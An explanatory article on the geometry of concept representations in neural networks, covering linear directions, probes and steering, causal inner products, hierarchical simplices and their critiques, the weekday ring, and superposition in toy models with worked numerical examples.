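# How neural networks arrange concepts internally, and where those concepts conflict

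## What does it mean for a network to represent a concept geometrically?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by sending numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many simple units called neurons, each of which produces one number for a given input. The list of these numbers is the layer's *activation*. Nobody gives the numbers a meaning in advance. Training adjusts the weights that connect one layer to the next until the network produces the right outputs, and whatever it has learned about red, Spanish or stop signs must be present somewhere in the activations those weights produce. Researchers who look for it there mostly describe it geometrically, in terms of directions, angles, distances and regions.

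A layer's activations are a list of numbers, one per neuron, which are literally the coordinates of a point. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, three fix a point in a room, and 512 fix a point in a space of 512 dimensions. No one can picture that space, but distance and angle follow the same formulas there. It is called *activation space*, or latent space in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives typical sizes of 512 dimensions for the layer from which the image classifier ResNet-18 computes its output, and 4,096 for the language model Llama 3 8B. The same list of numbers can also be treated as a vector, an arrow from the origin to the point.

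Most language models today are transformers, and in a transformer the space that matters most is the *residual stream*. The model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each. Every layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which reworks each token's vector on its own. Both read the running vector and add their output to it. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after a given layer as

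h = h₀ + Σₖ (attentionₖ + MLPₖ)

where h₀ is the token's starting vector and the sum runs over all layers k up to that point. Because the modules only add, what layer 3 writes is still there for layer 20 to read, unless something in between writes its opposite.

### Concepts, features and neurons

Researchers often use *concept* and *feature* as synonyms, but the distinction is useful. A concept is a property that a person can name, such as "red" or "in French". A feature is a property that the network represents, whether or not anyone has a word for it. Not everyone uses the words this way. Barez and colleagues count any reusable unit of information as a concept, nameable or not, and use "feature" for the structure in activation space that carries it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions of a feature without committing firmly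 to any of them.

An experiment with the board game Othello shows why the distinction matters. It used *probes*, small classifiers that researchers train to read a property from activations. They collect activations for inputs with and without the property and fit a simple rule, usually one weight per dimension plus a constant. If the rule works on new inputs, the activations contain the information. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nanda and colleagues trained such probes on a language model that had learned from records of Othello games. Probes for black stones against white stones reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99 per cent. The feature in the model was whether a stone belonged to the player about to move, rather than its colour, which a spectator would name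 first.

The simplest arrangement would give each concept its own neuron. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, contrasts this local view with a distributed one, in which every neuron helps encode many concepts. Networks show some of both. Elhage and colleagues point to neurons in the vision model InceptionV1 that respond cleanly to curves, and report that such neurons seem rare in large language models. There is little reason to expect them in the residual stream, because no operation there treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions, so a feature may lie along any direction.

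### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that features are directions grew out of work on word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that the step from "queen" to "king" is roughly the same vector as the step from "woman" to "man". One arrow, it seemed, stood for gender. Elhage and colleagues made the general claim popular as the *linear representation hypothesis*. In the notation of Stevinson and colleagues it reads

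h ≈ Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ

Here h is the activation for one input, and j indexes the M features. Each vⱼ is the direction of feature j, a vector that stays the same for every input. Each aⱼ is a number that measures how strongly this input shows feature j, and it is zero when the feature is absent. The ≈ allows for a part of h that the sum does not capture. If two inputs differ only in how French they are, say by an amount k, their activations should differ by about k times the direction for French.

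Elhage and colleagues stress that a network needs a highly nonlinear computation to work out from pixels whether a picture contains a dog. The hypothesis is only that the network stores the result linearly.

The strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature has a direction, is false. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example. The weak version, that some features have directions, is hard to refute because a defender can answer any counterexample by saying that the hypothesis doesn't cover that feature. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to name one model, one location in it, one feature and one set of inputs. Early word-vector results support this, since they suggest that a direction that works for one list of words may not exist for another. The GloVe embeddings solved 75 per cent of analogies like the king-and-queen one on the original tests,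 but fewer than 30 per cent on a larger benchmark.

A probe may find a direction that the network never uses, since a property can remain in the activations from earlier processing without affecting any later layer. *Steering* tests for this. The experimenter adds a multiple of a concept vector to the activation while the model runs, replacing h with h + αv, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Arditi and colleagues, for instance, made models more or less likely to refuse requests by changing activations along a single direction. Barez and colleagues treat such results as evidence of causal influence, but warn that one intervention can change several features at once.

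Probes and most steering vectors start from a concept the researcher has already chosen, whereas a *sparse autoencoder* can find directions without a list of concepts. It is a second network, trained to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. These directions and their coefficients are candidates for the vⱼ and aⱼ in the formula. In Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, one such direction corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and turning it up steered the model's text towards the bridge. However, two autoencoders that start from different random seeds can learn substantially different features, so the learned set is not a definitive list of the model's concepts.

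### Reading one feature among many

Suppose the formula holds, and a later layer wants to know how strongly feature j is present. The natural method is to project the activation onto vⱼ by taking the dot product, that is, by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. Substituting the sum for h gives

vⱼ · h = aⱼ (vⱼ · vⱼ) + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

where the sum now runs over every feature i other than j. If all the directions have length one, vⱼ · vⱼ equals 1 and the reading becomes

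vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

The first term is the intended value. The second is *interference*, a false contribution from the other active features, each in proportion to its strength and to its overlap with vⱼ. The usual measure of overlap is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which equals their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For vectors of length one, it equals the dot product.

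In two dimensions, for example, let concept A lie along (1, 0) and concept B along (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length one, so their cosine is their dot product, 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6.

| What the activation holds | h | Reading on A | Reading on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units of A, no B | (2, 0) | 2 | 1.2 |
| 1 unit of B, no A | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1 |
| 2 units of A, 1 of B | (2.6, 0.8) | 2.6 | 2.2 |

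In the first row, B is absent but its reading is 1.2, which is higher than in the second row, where B is present. Any threshold that a later layer applied to this reading alone would get at least one of the two rows wrong.

Interference can also lower a reading. If B pointed along (−0.6, 0.8), two units of A would lower B's reading by 1.2. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call the two cases positive and negative interference. They also note that the vector that writes a feature can differ from the vector that reads it, which matters when measuring overlaps. Reading B with (0, 1.25) gives exactly 1 for each unit of B and nothing for A. Reading A with (1, −0.75) likewise gives 1 for each unit of A and nothing for B. These readers remove the interference, although the concept vectors still have a cosine of 0.6. To keep interference low, each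 reader must be nearly perpendicular to the *other* features' directions.

This correction cannot remove all interference when there are more concepts than dimensions. If a third concept C lies along (0, 1) in the same two-dimensional space, each unit of C adds 1.25 to the corrected reading for B and subtracts 0.75 from the one for A. Networks in superposition, which store more features than they have dimensions, have the same problem on a larger scale. On ordinary inputs, though, most of the aᵢ are zero, which keeps the total interference small.

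Cosines also depend on the choice of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues note that a model behaves identically if one applies a linear map to its word embeddings and undoes it in the weights that follow. But the map can change the angles between embeddings. For example, a map that leaves (1, 0) unchanged and sends (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1) reduces their cosine from 0.6 to zero. Park, Choe and Veitch responded by replacing the ordinary dot product with one that accounts for how the model's output vectors vary together. Under this product, concepts that can change independently, such as English to French and male to female, should be at right angles. Other researchers later weakened that result by observing that even random concepts are nearly at right angles in high-dimensional spaces. A cosine alone is therefore only a clue to interference, and it needs to be checked against what the network's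 later layers use.

### Concepts as regions

Well before the current work on language models, Peter Gärdenfors of Lund University proposed a different geometry, originally for human thought. In his *conceptual spaces*, the axes are qualities people use to judge how similar things are, such as hue, pitch or weight. An object is a point and a concept is a region. *Grounding Psychological Shape Space in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of the concept of an apple, which combines the regions for red in the colour domain, round in the shape domain and sweet in the taste domain.

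Gärdenfors holds that natural properties occupy *convex* regions, meaning that if two points belong to a region, so does every point between them. According to *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (2024), he supports this with experiments on how people divide up colours and with the ease of learning convex regions. Convexity also fits the psychology of prototypes, the most typical members of a category. People recognise a robin as a bird faster than they recognise a penguin as one. In *Reasoning about Categories in Conceptual Spaces*, Gärdenfors and Williams build categories by assigning every point to the nearest prototype. With ordinary straight-line distance, the resulting regions are always convex. Some other distances can produce non-convex regions, although every point between a member and its prototype is still a member. Opponents of the convexity requirement include Hernández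 Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*.

The rule also works in the two-dimensional example. Suppose one prototype is at two units of A, which is (2, 0), and the other is at two units of B, which is (1.2, 1.6). The activation that gave the false reading of 1.2 on B is now the same point as A's prototype, so the rule assigns it to A. The point (2, 1) is at distance 1 from both prototypes, which makes it a borderline case. The linear formula instead describes it as 1.25 units of A plus 1.25 units of B, with both concepts fully present. Which description is better depends on the concepts. An apple can be both red and round, but red and orange are alternatives for any one patch of its skin. Gärdenfors's scheme distinguishes these cases by dividing space only among properties in the same domain and letting properties from different domains combine.

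A direction also doesn't specify a typical case. Along a direction for A, an activation of (20, 0) has ten times as much A as (2, 0). But it is 18 units from the prototype at (2, 0), so it is far from typical even though it is still in A's region. Adding a threshold gives a direction a boundary, as when a probe sorts activations into two classes or a neuron outputs zero below a certain level of input. Everything on one side of this flat boundary forms a convex region, but that region has no centre to serve as a prototype.

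Borderline cases need more than a sharp boundary between concepts. Gärdenfors and Williams give the example of Archaeopteryx, which falls between bird and reptile. They suggest giving a concept an inner zone of clear members and an outer limit beyond which nothing belongs, with the doubtful cases in between. In *Vagueness: A Conceptual Spaces Approach*, Douven, Decock and colleagues regard the treatment of vagueness as an open problem for the framework. Neural networks add a further difficulty because the axes of activation space are not labelled "hue" or "sweetness", so anyone who wants to draw regions there must first find out which distances are meaningful.

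An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the model errs, although the correct answer has not changed. In the earlier example, an activation at (2, 0.9) belongs to A and one at (2, 1.1) belongs to B, so a small push in the right direction can move an activation across the boundary. The attacker controls only the input, and has to find a change to the pixels or words that produces this push. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that attackers could exploit the interference term, because a crafted input can activate features in combinations that natural data never produce.

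## What shapes do concepts take in real networks?

Most researchers expect a network to represent a two-sided contrast, such as male and female or English and French, with a single direction. But "the direction for male and female" can mean the line along which pairs such as "king" and "queen" differ, the weights of a probe that measures the contrast, or the vector that changes the model's output when an experimenter adds it to the model's activations. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out when these agree.

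### Two-way contrasts

Their argument starts from the last step of a language model. The model holds one vector γ(y) for each token y that it can output, known as the token's unembedding vector. It takes the dot product of this vector with the final activation λ(x) for the text x, and turns the results into probabilities:

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

A contrast such as male-to-female can therefore appear both as a step between token vectors, γ("queen") − γ("king"), and as a step between activations, λ("She is the") − λ("He is the"). Park, Choe and Veitch proved that when all such pairs share a common step, the token direction works as a probe and the activation direction works for steering. Adding the activation vector makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" but does not change the odds of "king" relative to the French "roi".

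A linear map can change the angle between two concepts without changing the model's output, as with the word embeddings that Elhage and colleagues discuss, so training does not determine that angle. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, a 2026 paper, concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

Park, Choe and Veitch choose among the possible geometries by requiring *causally separable* concepts to be at right angles. Two concepts are causally separable if each can change freely without the other. For example, English-to-French and male-to-female are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word cannot be in French and Russian at once. They call any substitute for the dot product that meets this requirement a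 *causal inner product*.

To compute one, they assume that learning that a random vocabulary word is French reveals almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to a family of products, of which they use the simplest:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ C⁻¹ v

Here C is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, which measures how their coordinates vary together across the vocabulary. Using this product is equivalent to *whitening* the space (stretching and squeezing it until the token vectors vary equally in every direction) and then taking ordinary dot products.

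A four-word vocabulary shows the effect. "King" is at (0, 0), "queen" at (1, 0), "roi" at (0.6, 0.8) and "reine" at (1.6, 0.8), which form a parallelogram. The male-to-female vector is (1, 0) and the English-to-French vector is (0.6, 0.8), so their ordinary cosine is 0.6. The covariance matrix of the four words has rows (0.34, 0.12) and (0.12, 0.16), and its inverse has rows (4, −3) and (−3, 8.5). Using this inverse, the causal inner product of the two contrasts is 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0, and whitening turns the parallelogram into a square.

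Park, Choe and Veitch found common directions for various contrasts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, and used word pairs to build working probes and steering vectors.

### Categories and hierarchies

Unlike "male", "animal" has no natural opposite. In June 2024, Park, Choe and colleagues extended the theory to such concepts in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* by giving each one a vector with a definite length as well as a direction. After whitening, every animal word should have the same positive dot product with the "animal" vector, and every other word should have a dot product of zero.

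A category such as {mammal, bird, fish, reptile} then becomes a *polytope*, the generalization of a polygon to any number of dimensions, with one member's vector at each corner. The theory predicts the simplest kind of polytope, a simplex, so three members form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron.

It also predicts right angles between the levels of a hierarchy. All animal words have the same dot product with the "animal" vector, whether or not they are mammals. The step from "animal" to "mammal" can therefore have no component along "animal":

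animal · (mammal − animal) = 0

The vectors for "animal" and "mammal" are far from perpendicular, even though the step from one to the other is perpendicular to "animal". For example, if "animal" is (1, 0) and "mammal" is (1, 0.8), the step between them is (0, 0.8), but the cosine of the two vectors is 0.78. This large overlap would show up in a table of cosines, but it reflects only that every mammal is an animal.

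Park and colleagues tested their predictions on Gemma-2B, a language model with 2,048 dimensions, using 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. For each concept, they collected the tokens that fall under it and estimated a vector from the tokens' whitened unembeddings. Plots of the animal words showed the predicted simplices and right angles.

### How close to a right angle is chance?

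A right angle between two vectors is informative only if right angles rarely arise by chance. The dot product of two random unit vectors in n dimensions is a sum of n terms, each as likely to be negative as positive, so it averages zero. Each term has a variance of about 1/n², so the sum has a variance of 1/n. For unit vectors, the dot product equals the cosine of the angle between them, so the typical size of the cosine is 1/√n.

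| Dimensions | Example | Typical cosine of two random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | a sheet of paper | 0.71 |
| 768 | the vision model DINOv2-B | 0.036 |
| 2,048 | Gemma-2B | 0.022 |
| 4,096 | Llama 3 8B | 0.016 (1/64) |

In 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically lie within about a degree of a right angle. The typical size of their cosine is about 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions, so a cosine of 0.3 would be 19 times the typical chance value. This estimate assumes that directions spread evenly, as they do after whitening. Raw activations often vary much more along some directions than others, and random combinations of them can then overlap more than 1/√n suggests.

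In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues used this to object to both sets of results. They ran Park and colleagues' code on material that should not produce the same shapes. In a set of emotion words, joy and sadness came out at right angles, where the critics expected opposite directions. Five nonsense categories, each with about a hundred unrelated objects, also gave right angles between category and member, and they formed simplices as the animals did. When the critics replaced Gemma's token vectors with random, untrained ones, the animal words still showed both shapes.

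The emotion test is the weakest of these objections. Park and colleagues' theory would treat joy and sadness as two members of one category, and so as two corners of a simplex, which don't have to be opposites. The tests with nonsense categories and untrained vectors are much harder to rebut, because the structure they find cannot come from anything the model learned.

Golechha and colleagues explain the right angles with a toy vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions. Whitening makes the six token vectors perpendicular to one another, whatever their original directions. An invented concept, "blegg", covers a, b and c, and a narrower one, "lant", covers only a. If each token vector has length one and each concept's vector is the average of its tokens' vectors, the dot product of "blegg" with "lant" is 1/3, and so is the dot product of "blegg" with itself, 3 × (1/3)². So "blegg"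 is perpendicular to the step from "blegg" to "lant", just as "animal" is to the step towards "mammal". (Golechha and colleagues add the vectors instead of averaging them, which breaks this equation but not the argument.) The same calculation works for any two lists of tokens if one list contains the other. Real models have more tokens than dimensions, so whitening cannot make all their vectors exactly perpendicular, but in 2,048 dimensions it gets close.

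Simplices are even easier to find. Any three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and any four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. Random points in 2,048 dimensions almost never do either. Finding a concept outside another category's polytope is also uninformative, because a random vector almost always lies outside it too.

The critics also object that the theory defines concepts using pairs of single tokens that differ in only one respect. It is unclear what those pairs would be for "truthfulness" or "sycophancy". Even "king" and "queen" differ in more than gender, since they also name different playing cards and begin with different letters.

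Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) gave a partial answer in an April conference talk. They compared the cosines between concept vectors with distances in the WordNet hierarchy, and showed the same comparison for shuffled vectors as a control. The unshuffled cosines reflected the hierarchy. This suggests that the cosines carry information about meaning, but the right angles are still not good evidence, because random token vectors also produce them. Part of the match may also come from the word lists, since every token that counts towards "mammal" also counts towards "animal".

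*When Language Representations Interact*, a June 2026 study, applied the causal inner product to languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Four languages formed a tetrahedron roughly perpendicular to the direction of their family, such as Germanic. That arrangement could arise by chance, but the study also found that more similar languages lay closer together, which neither whitening nor high dimension would produce by itself.

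### The ring of weekdays

Some concepts have a circular order. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (May 2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for features that need at least two dimensions. They called such a feature *irreducible* if no rotation of its axes splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. A location, for example, splits into latitude and longitude, which are independent. A feature for dog breeds might split into parts that never occur together if each breed had its own direction.

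Researchers have searched for such shapes using sparse autoencoders. They grouped the learned directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt the model's activations from one group at a time, and scored how hard each resulting cloud of points was to split. In GPT-2, they found separate circles for weekdays, months, and years of the twentieth century, each in calendar order. Out of 1,000 groups, the weekday group ranked 9th on this score, the year group 15th, and the month group 28th. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

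On an ideal circle, weekday number d sits at (cos 2πd/7, sin 2πd/7). Neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.62 within the plane of the circle, while days three apart have a cosine similarity of −0.90. These overlaps are large and are part of how the model distinguishes the days.

To see whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues asked questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 versions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 answered 8, about what guessing would give, although it also has the circle. In the two larger models, they then moved the starting day to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of that activation to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a question starting from that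 other day.

So later layers do read the day from the circle, but this doesn't show that the model adds days by rotating around it. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites later work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition for such questions.

Engels and colleagues also suggested that the ring might represent time continuously, because "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues tested this idea, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, and argued against it. They found the same shifts, but these were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

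They then steered the model just before it predicted an hour, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday's activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally long push along a separate direction, from "late" to "early", made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier, and the reverse push made it 1.1 hours later. A random push of the same length had almost no effect.

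When a sentence left it unclear which of two days was meant, the activation mostly stayed in line with one of them and moved towards the centre of the ring, not into the gap between the two. In excerpts from the web, the points for one weekday seemed to spread into the gaps, mostly because the surrounding text shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted that common shift, seven clusters remained.

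Finally, Gupta and colleagues tested sensitivity by changing the activation slightly in layer 2 and measuring the effect in layer 28. The effect was smallest near the seven days and larger between them, which fits seven separate states. They are somewhat cautious about this result because part of the pattern comes from the model's scores for the seven weekday words, and because low sensitivity may not mark where natural activations fall.

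The order of the days is harder to dismiss. Seven points can be arranged around a loop in 360 ways, ignoring starting point and direction. Whenever Gupta and colleagues fitted a ring, the shortest loop through the seven average activations put the days in calendar order. Their result may also be special to weekdays, which are separate items. Hue varies continuously, so the ring of hues that researchers report in vision-language models could behave differently.

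### Overlaps that follow meaning

If features were independent, their directions would be unrelated. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, tested this against human judgement. They used a survey in which 1,750 people had rated 360 words on scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, and kept 32 of the scales. For each scale, they built a direction in the model by taking ten pairs of opposites, subtracting one word's average activation from the other's, and averaging the ten differences.

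In Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B, a word's position along a direction correlated with its human rating at just over 0.3 to above 0.8, depending on the scale. When people's ratings on two scales tended to rise together, the directions for those scales tended to have a high cosine similarity. The three largest components of the 32 directions accounted for more than 45 per cent of the variance in the small model and more than 33 per cent in the large one. If the directions were perpendicular and equal in length, any three components would account for only 9.4 per cent.

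Kozlowski and Boutyline also tested whether the overlaps affect behaviour. They steered a word such as "piano" towards "beautiful" and asked the model whether it associated the word more with "soft" or "hard". Across pairs of scales, the change in the second rating grew with the cosine between the two directions. These changes were much smaller in the 70B model, but so was the effect of steering on the intended scale. This is direct evidence that changing one concept can change another that overlaps with it, at least when an experimenter pushes the activation by a third of its length.

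Each of these directions is an average over several prompts, which can hide large shifts between prompts. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured such shifts in 23 models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence and again in sentences that drew attention to something specific, such as the word's sensory properties or a typical situation. Subtracting a word's activation in the neutral sentence from its activation in another sentence gives the shift that the context causes.

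No single direction described these shifts, as the largest component explained only 7 to 15 per cent of their variance. But they were partly aligned. By Hu and colleagues' figures, a typical shift was about 38 to 50 degrees from the average direction, whereas unrelated directions would be about 90 degrees from it. Context tended to move concrete words in more uniform directions than abstract ones, and to move words less far when they had many close neighbours in meaning. These correlations were modest, between 0.2 and 0.4 in size.

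Models with different numbers of dimensions have no common axes, so Hu and colleagues tabulated how similar each word's shift was to every other word's within each model. They then compared the tables at the same relative depth, such as halfway through the layers. More capable models tended to have tables more like that of Qwen2.5-32B, the strongest model in the set. This resemblance had a correlation of 0.78 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but only 0.31 with model size, too weak to distinguish from chance. The relations in one model also helped predict how held-out words would shift in another, significantly better than chance. Relations between concepts may therefore carry over from one model to another, although each concept's position depends on the sentence it appears in.

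### Opposed pairs and regions in a vision model

Vision models also show large overlaps. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on DINOv2, a model that learns from unlabeled images and keeps a running vector for each patch of a picture. From 1.4 million images, they obtained a dictionary of 32,000 directions, with at most about eight active in a typical vector.

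Some pairs of directions were almost exactly opposite, such as those for a white versus a black shirt, vertical versus horizontal lines, and a person on the left versus the right. The autoencoder only allows positive amounts of each direction, so it needs two directions to cover both ends of a scale. A cosine near −1 marks the two ends of one property in these pairs, so it does not mean that two concepts are unrelated or in conflict.

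Fel and colleagues compared all the cosines with two baselines. One was a set of 32,000 random directions in the same 768 dimensions, where the largest cosine among the 512 million pairs should be about 0.2. The other was an arrangement they computed to minimize the largest overlap, which was 0.066. Most of the real directions were close to perpendicular, but the dictionary had more large overlaps than either baseline. The method forces each direction to be a mixture of real activations, which don't spread evenly through the space. This may explain some of the excess, but it would not explain the opposed pairs.

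In DINOv2, concepts that occur together had only a weak tendency to have similar directions, with a correlation of 0.28. In language models, *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that groups of features that occur together also lie together far more than they would if the geometry were random.

Fel and colleagues propose that concepts in DINOv2 are regions, much as in Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces. An image patch's activation might be the sum of a point near "rabbit" in a region of animals, a point near "brown" in a region of colours and a point near "fluffy" in a region of textures. Attention can build such sums because each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors and the model adds the heads' outputs. But this is true of attention in general, so it does not show that the regions match concepts. If they do, steering towards "rabbit" should stop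 working once the activation reaches the "rabbit" point, whereas steering along a pure direction would have no such limit. Different sets of regions can also add up to the same set of activations, so the final activations alone are not enough to recover the regions.

Researchers who study language models also treat concepts as regions and clouds of points. *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* (Schrage, Irie and Sompolinsky, 2024) applies to LLaMa-3-8B a theory from vision research that relates the geometry of categories to how well a classifier learns them from a few examples. The paper reports geometric properties, and changes across layers, that are unique to language models. Other work decomposes activations into local regions, or uses benchmarks such as *MAxBench* (2026) to test how well methods recover many-valued concepts.

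### Which shapes survive a proper baseline

A proper baseline repeats the whole procedure with only the meaning removed, for example by using random token vectors or nonsense categories. The simplices and the right angles between levels of a hierarchy also appear in such baselines, so finding them doesn't show that models represent hierarchies, though models may well do so.

The evidence that networks represent some concepts as single directions comes from adding those directions to activations. Adding the late–early direction shifted the predicted hour by more than an hour, while adding a random vector of the same length had almost no effect. The evidence also supports a ring of weekdays in calendar order, but not the idea that the ring is continuous. The idea that concepts occupy convex regions is still a hypothesis.

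The evidence is strongest for large overlaps between concepts. Evenly spread directions in thousands of dimensions almost never have a cosine far from zero, positive or negative, by chance. Kozlowski and Boutyline's overlaps also match human ratings and predict the side effects of steering. The near-zero entries in a map of concept overlaps are mostly what chance would produce, so the large entries are the ones that need an explanation.

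## Why do different concepts overlap?

Overlap between concepts has two main explanations. The first is *superposition*, in which the network stores more features than its activation space has dimensions. Some directions must therefore overlap, but this does little harm because few features are active at once. The second is that related concepts have something in common, and a network that represents the common part once can apply what it learns about one concept to the others. A network with unlimited room would keep this second kind of overlap because it is useful, but would not need the first.

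### A toy model of superposition

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in networks small enough to draw. The network receives a list of n feature strengths, squeezes it through a space with fewer than n dimensions, and tries to restore the list. Each strength is zero with a fixed probability, the *sparsity*, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network computes

h = W x

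x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction Wᵢ for feature i, so the first line is the linear representation formula from earlier. The second line reads each feature back with a dot product and adds a constant bias b. ReLU then replaces negative results with zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared difference between x and x′, weighting each feature's error by its importance I.

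Without the ReLU, storing more features than dimensions never pays. Elhage and colleagues show that the error then behaves like

Σ Iᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum falls when the network gives a feature a vector of length one, and the second rises with every overlap, positive or negative. The best solution puts the most important features at right angles, one per dimension, and drops the rest.

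When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes the errors that negative overlaps would cause. If feature j points away from the active feature i, the reading on j is negative and the ReLU turns it into zero, which is correct because j is inactive. Positive overlaps still cause errors, but a negative bias can cancel small ones.

Elhage and colleagues trained this network to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the other three. When each feature was inactive 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

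### Working through the pentagon

The corners are labelled A to E in order, and each direction has length one. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart (cosine 0.31), and all other pairs are 144 degrees apart (cosine −0.81). The readings before the bias and the ReLU are as follows.

| Active at strength 1 | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A and B | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.5 | −1.62 | −0.5 |
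| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

When only A is active, the ReLU removes the negative readings on C and D, and a bias of −0.31 removes the false readings on B and E. The bias also lowers the reading on A to 0.69. Training offsets this by making the vectors longer. With vectors of length 1.2 and a bias of −0.45, A at full strength reads 1 and the other features read 0, but any feature weaker than about 0.31 also reads 0.

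When A and B are present together, the original vectors and a bias of −0.31 give the correct values, 1 for both and 0 for the other three.

The readings go wrong when A and C are both present. B is absent, but it is next to both of them, and each adds 0.31 to its reading, for a total of 0.62. A and C point largely away from each other, so each lowers the other's reading to 0.19. The same bias of −0.31 now erases A and C and leaves B at 0.31. A bias of −0.62 would remove the false B, but it would also remove any real B weaker than 0.62. A better method of reading the activation would not help either, because A and C at full strength produce exactly the same activation as B alone at strength 0.62.

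The pentagon is therefore a good arrangement only if such pairs are rare. In one of the experiments that produced it, each feature was active 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. At that rate, about 20 per cent of inputs have exactly one active feature and only 2.3 per cent have two or more. If each feature were active half the time, 81 per cent of inputs would have two or more.

The network switches abruptly between arrangements. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the pentagon changed to two opposite pairs, and the network stopped representing the rare feature. With 400 features in 30 dimensions, the network packed features into small shapes such as pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Many of these shapes lay at right angles to one another, which limits how many features can interfere with each other. Elhage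 and colleagues suspected that some of this structure was "too elegant to be true" of networks in general.

The arrangement also depends on which features occur together. Features that always appeared together ended up at right angles when there was room and side by side when there wasn't, and with still less sparsity they merged into one direction. Features that never appeared together ended up opposite each other. (The same toy model gave early evidence of a link between superposition and adversarial examples.)

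In language models, by contrast, related concepts tend to have similar directions. Sharing directions wouldn't help the toy network, because its only task is to restore each concept's strength separately. The toy network can therefore show how lack of room affects a network, but it shows little about the effect of similarity in meaning.

### How many features fit?

The mathematical theory behind superposition is *compressed sensing*, which recovers a long list of numbers from a few measurements when nearly all of the numbers are zero. Garg and colleagues restate its central theorem for a space with d dimensions, where at most k of m features are active for any input. If d is at least a constant times k log(m/k), there is a set of m directions that allows every such combination of features to be recovered exactly. The recovery method picks the list of feature strengths with the smallest total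 among those that would produce the observed activation.

In the pentagon, this method works when one feature is active but fails when A and C are active together. It chooses B instead, because B produces the same activation with a strength of 0.62, less than the total of 2 for A and C. Recovery is possible only if no two permitted combinations produce the same activation. This requires at least 2k dimensions for combinations of k features, so pairs need at least four, and the pentagon has two.

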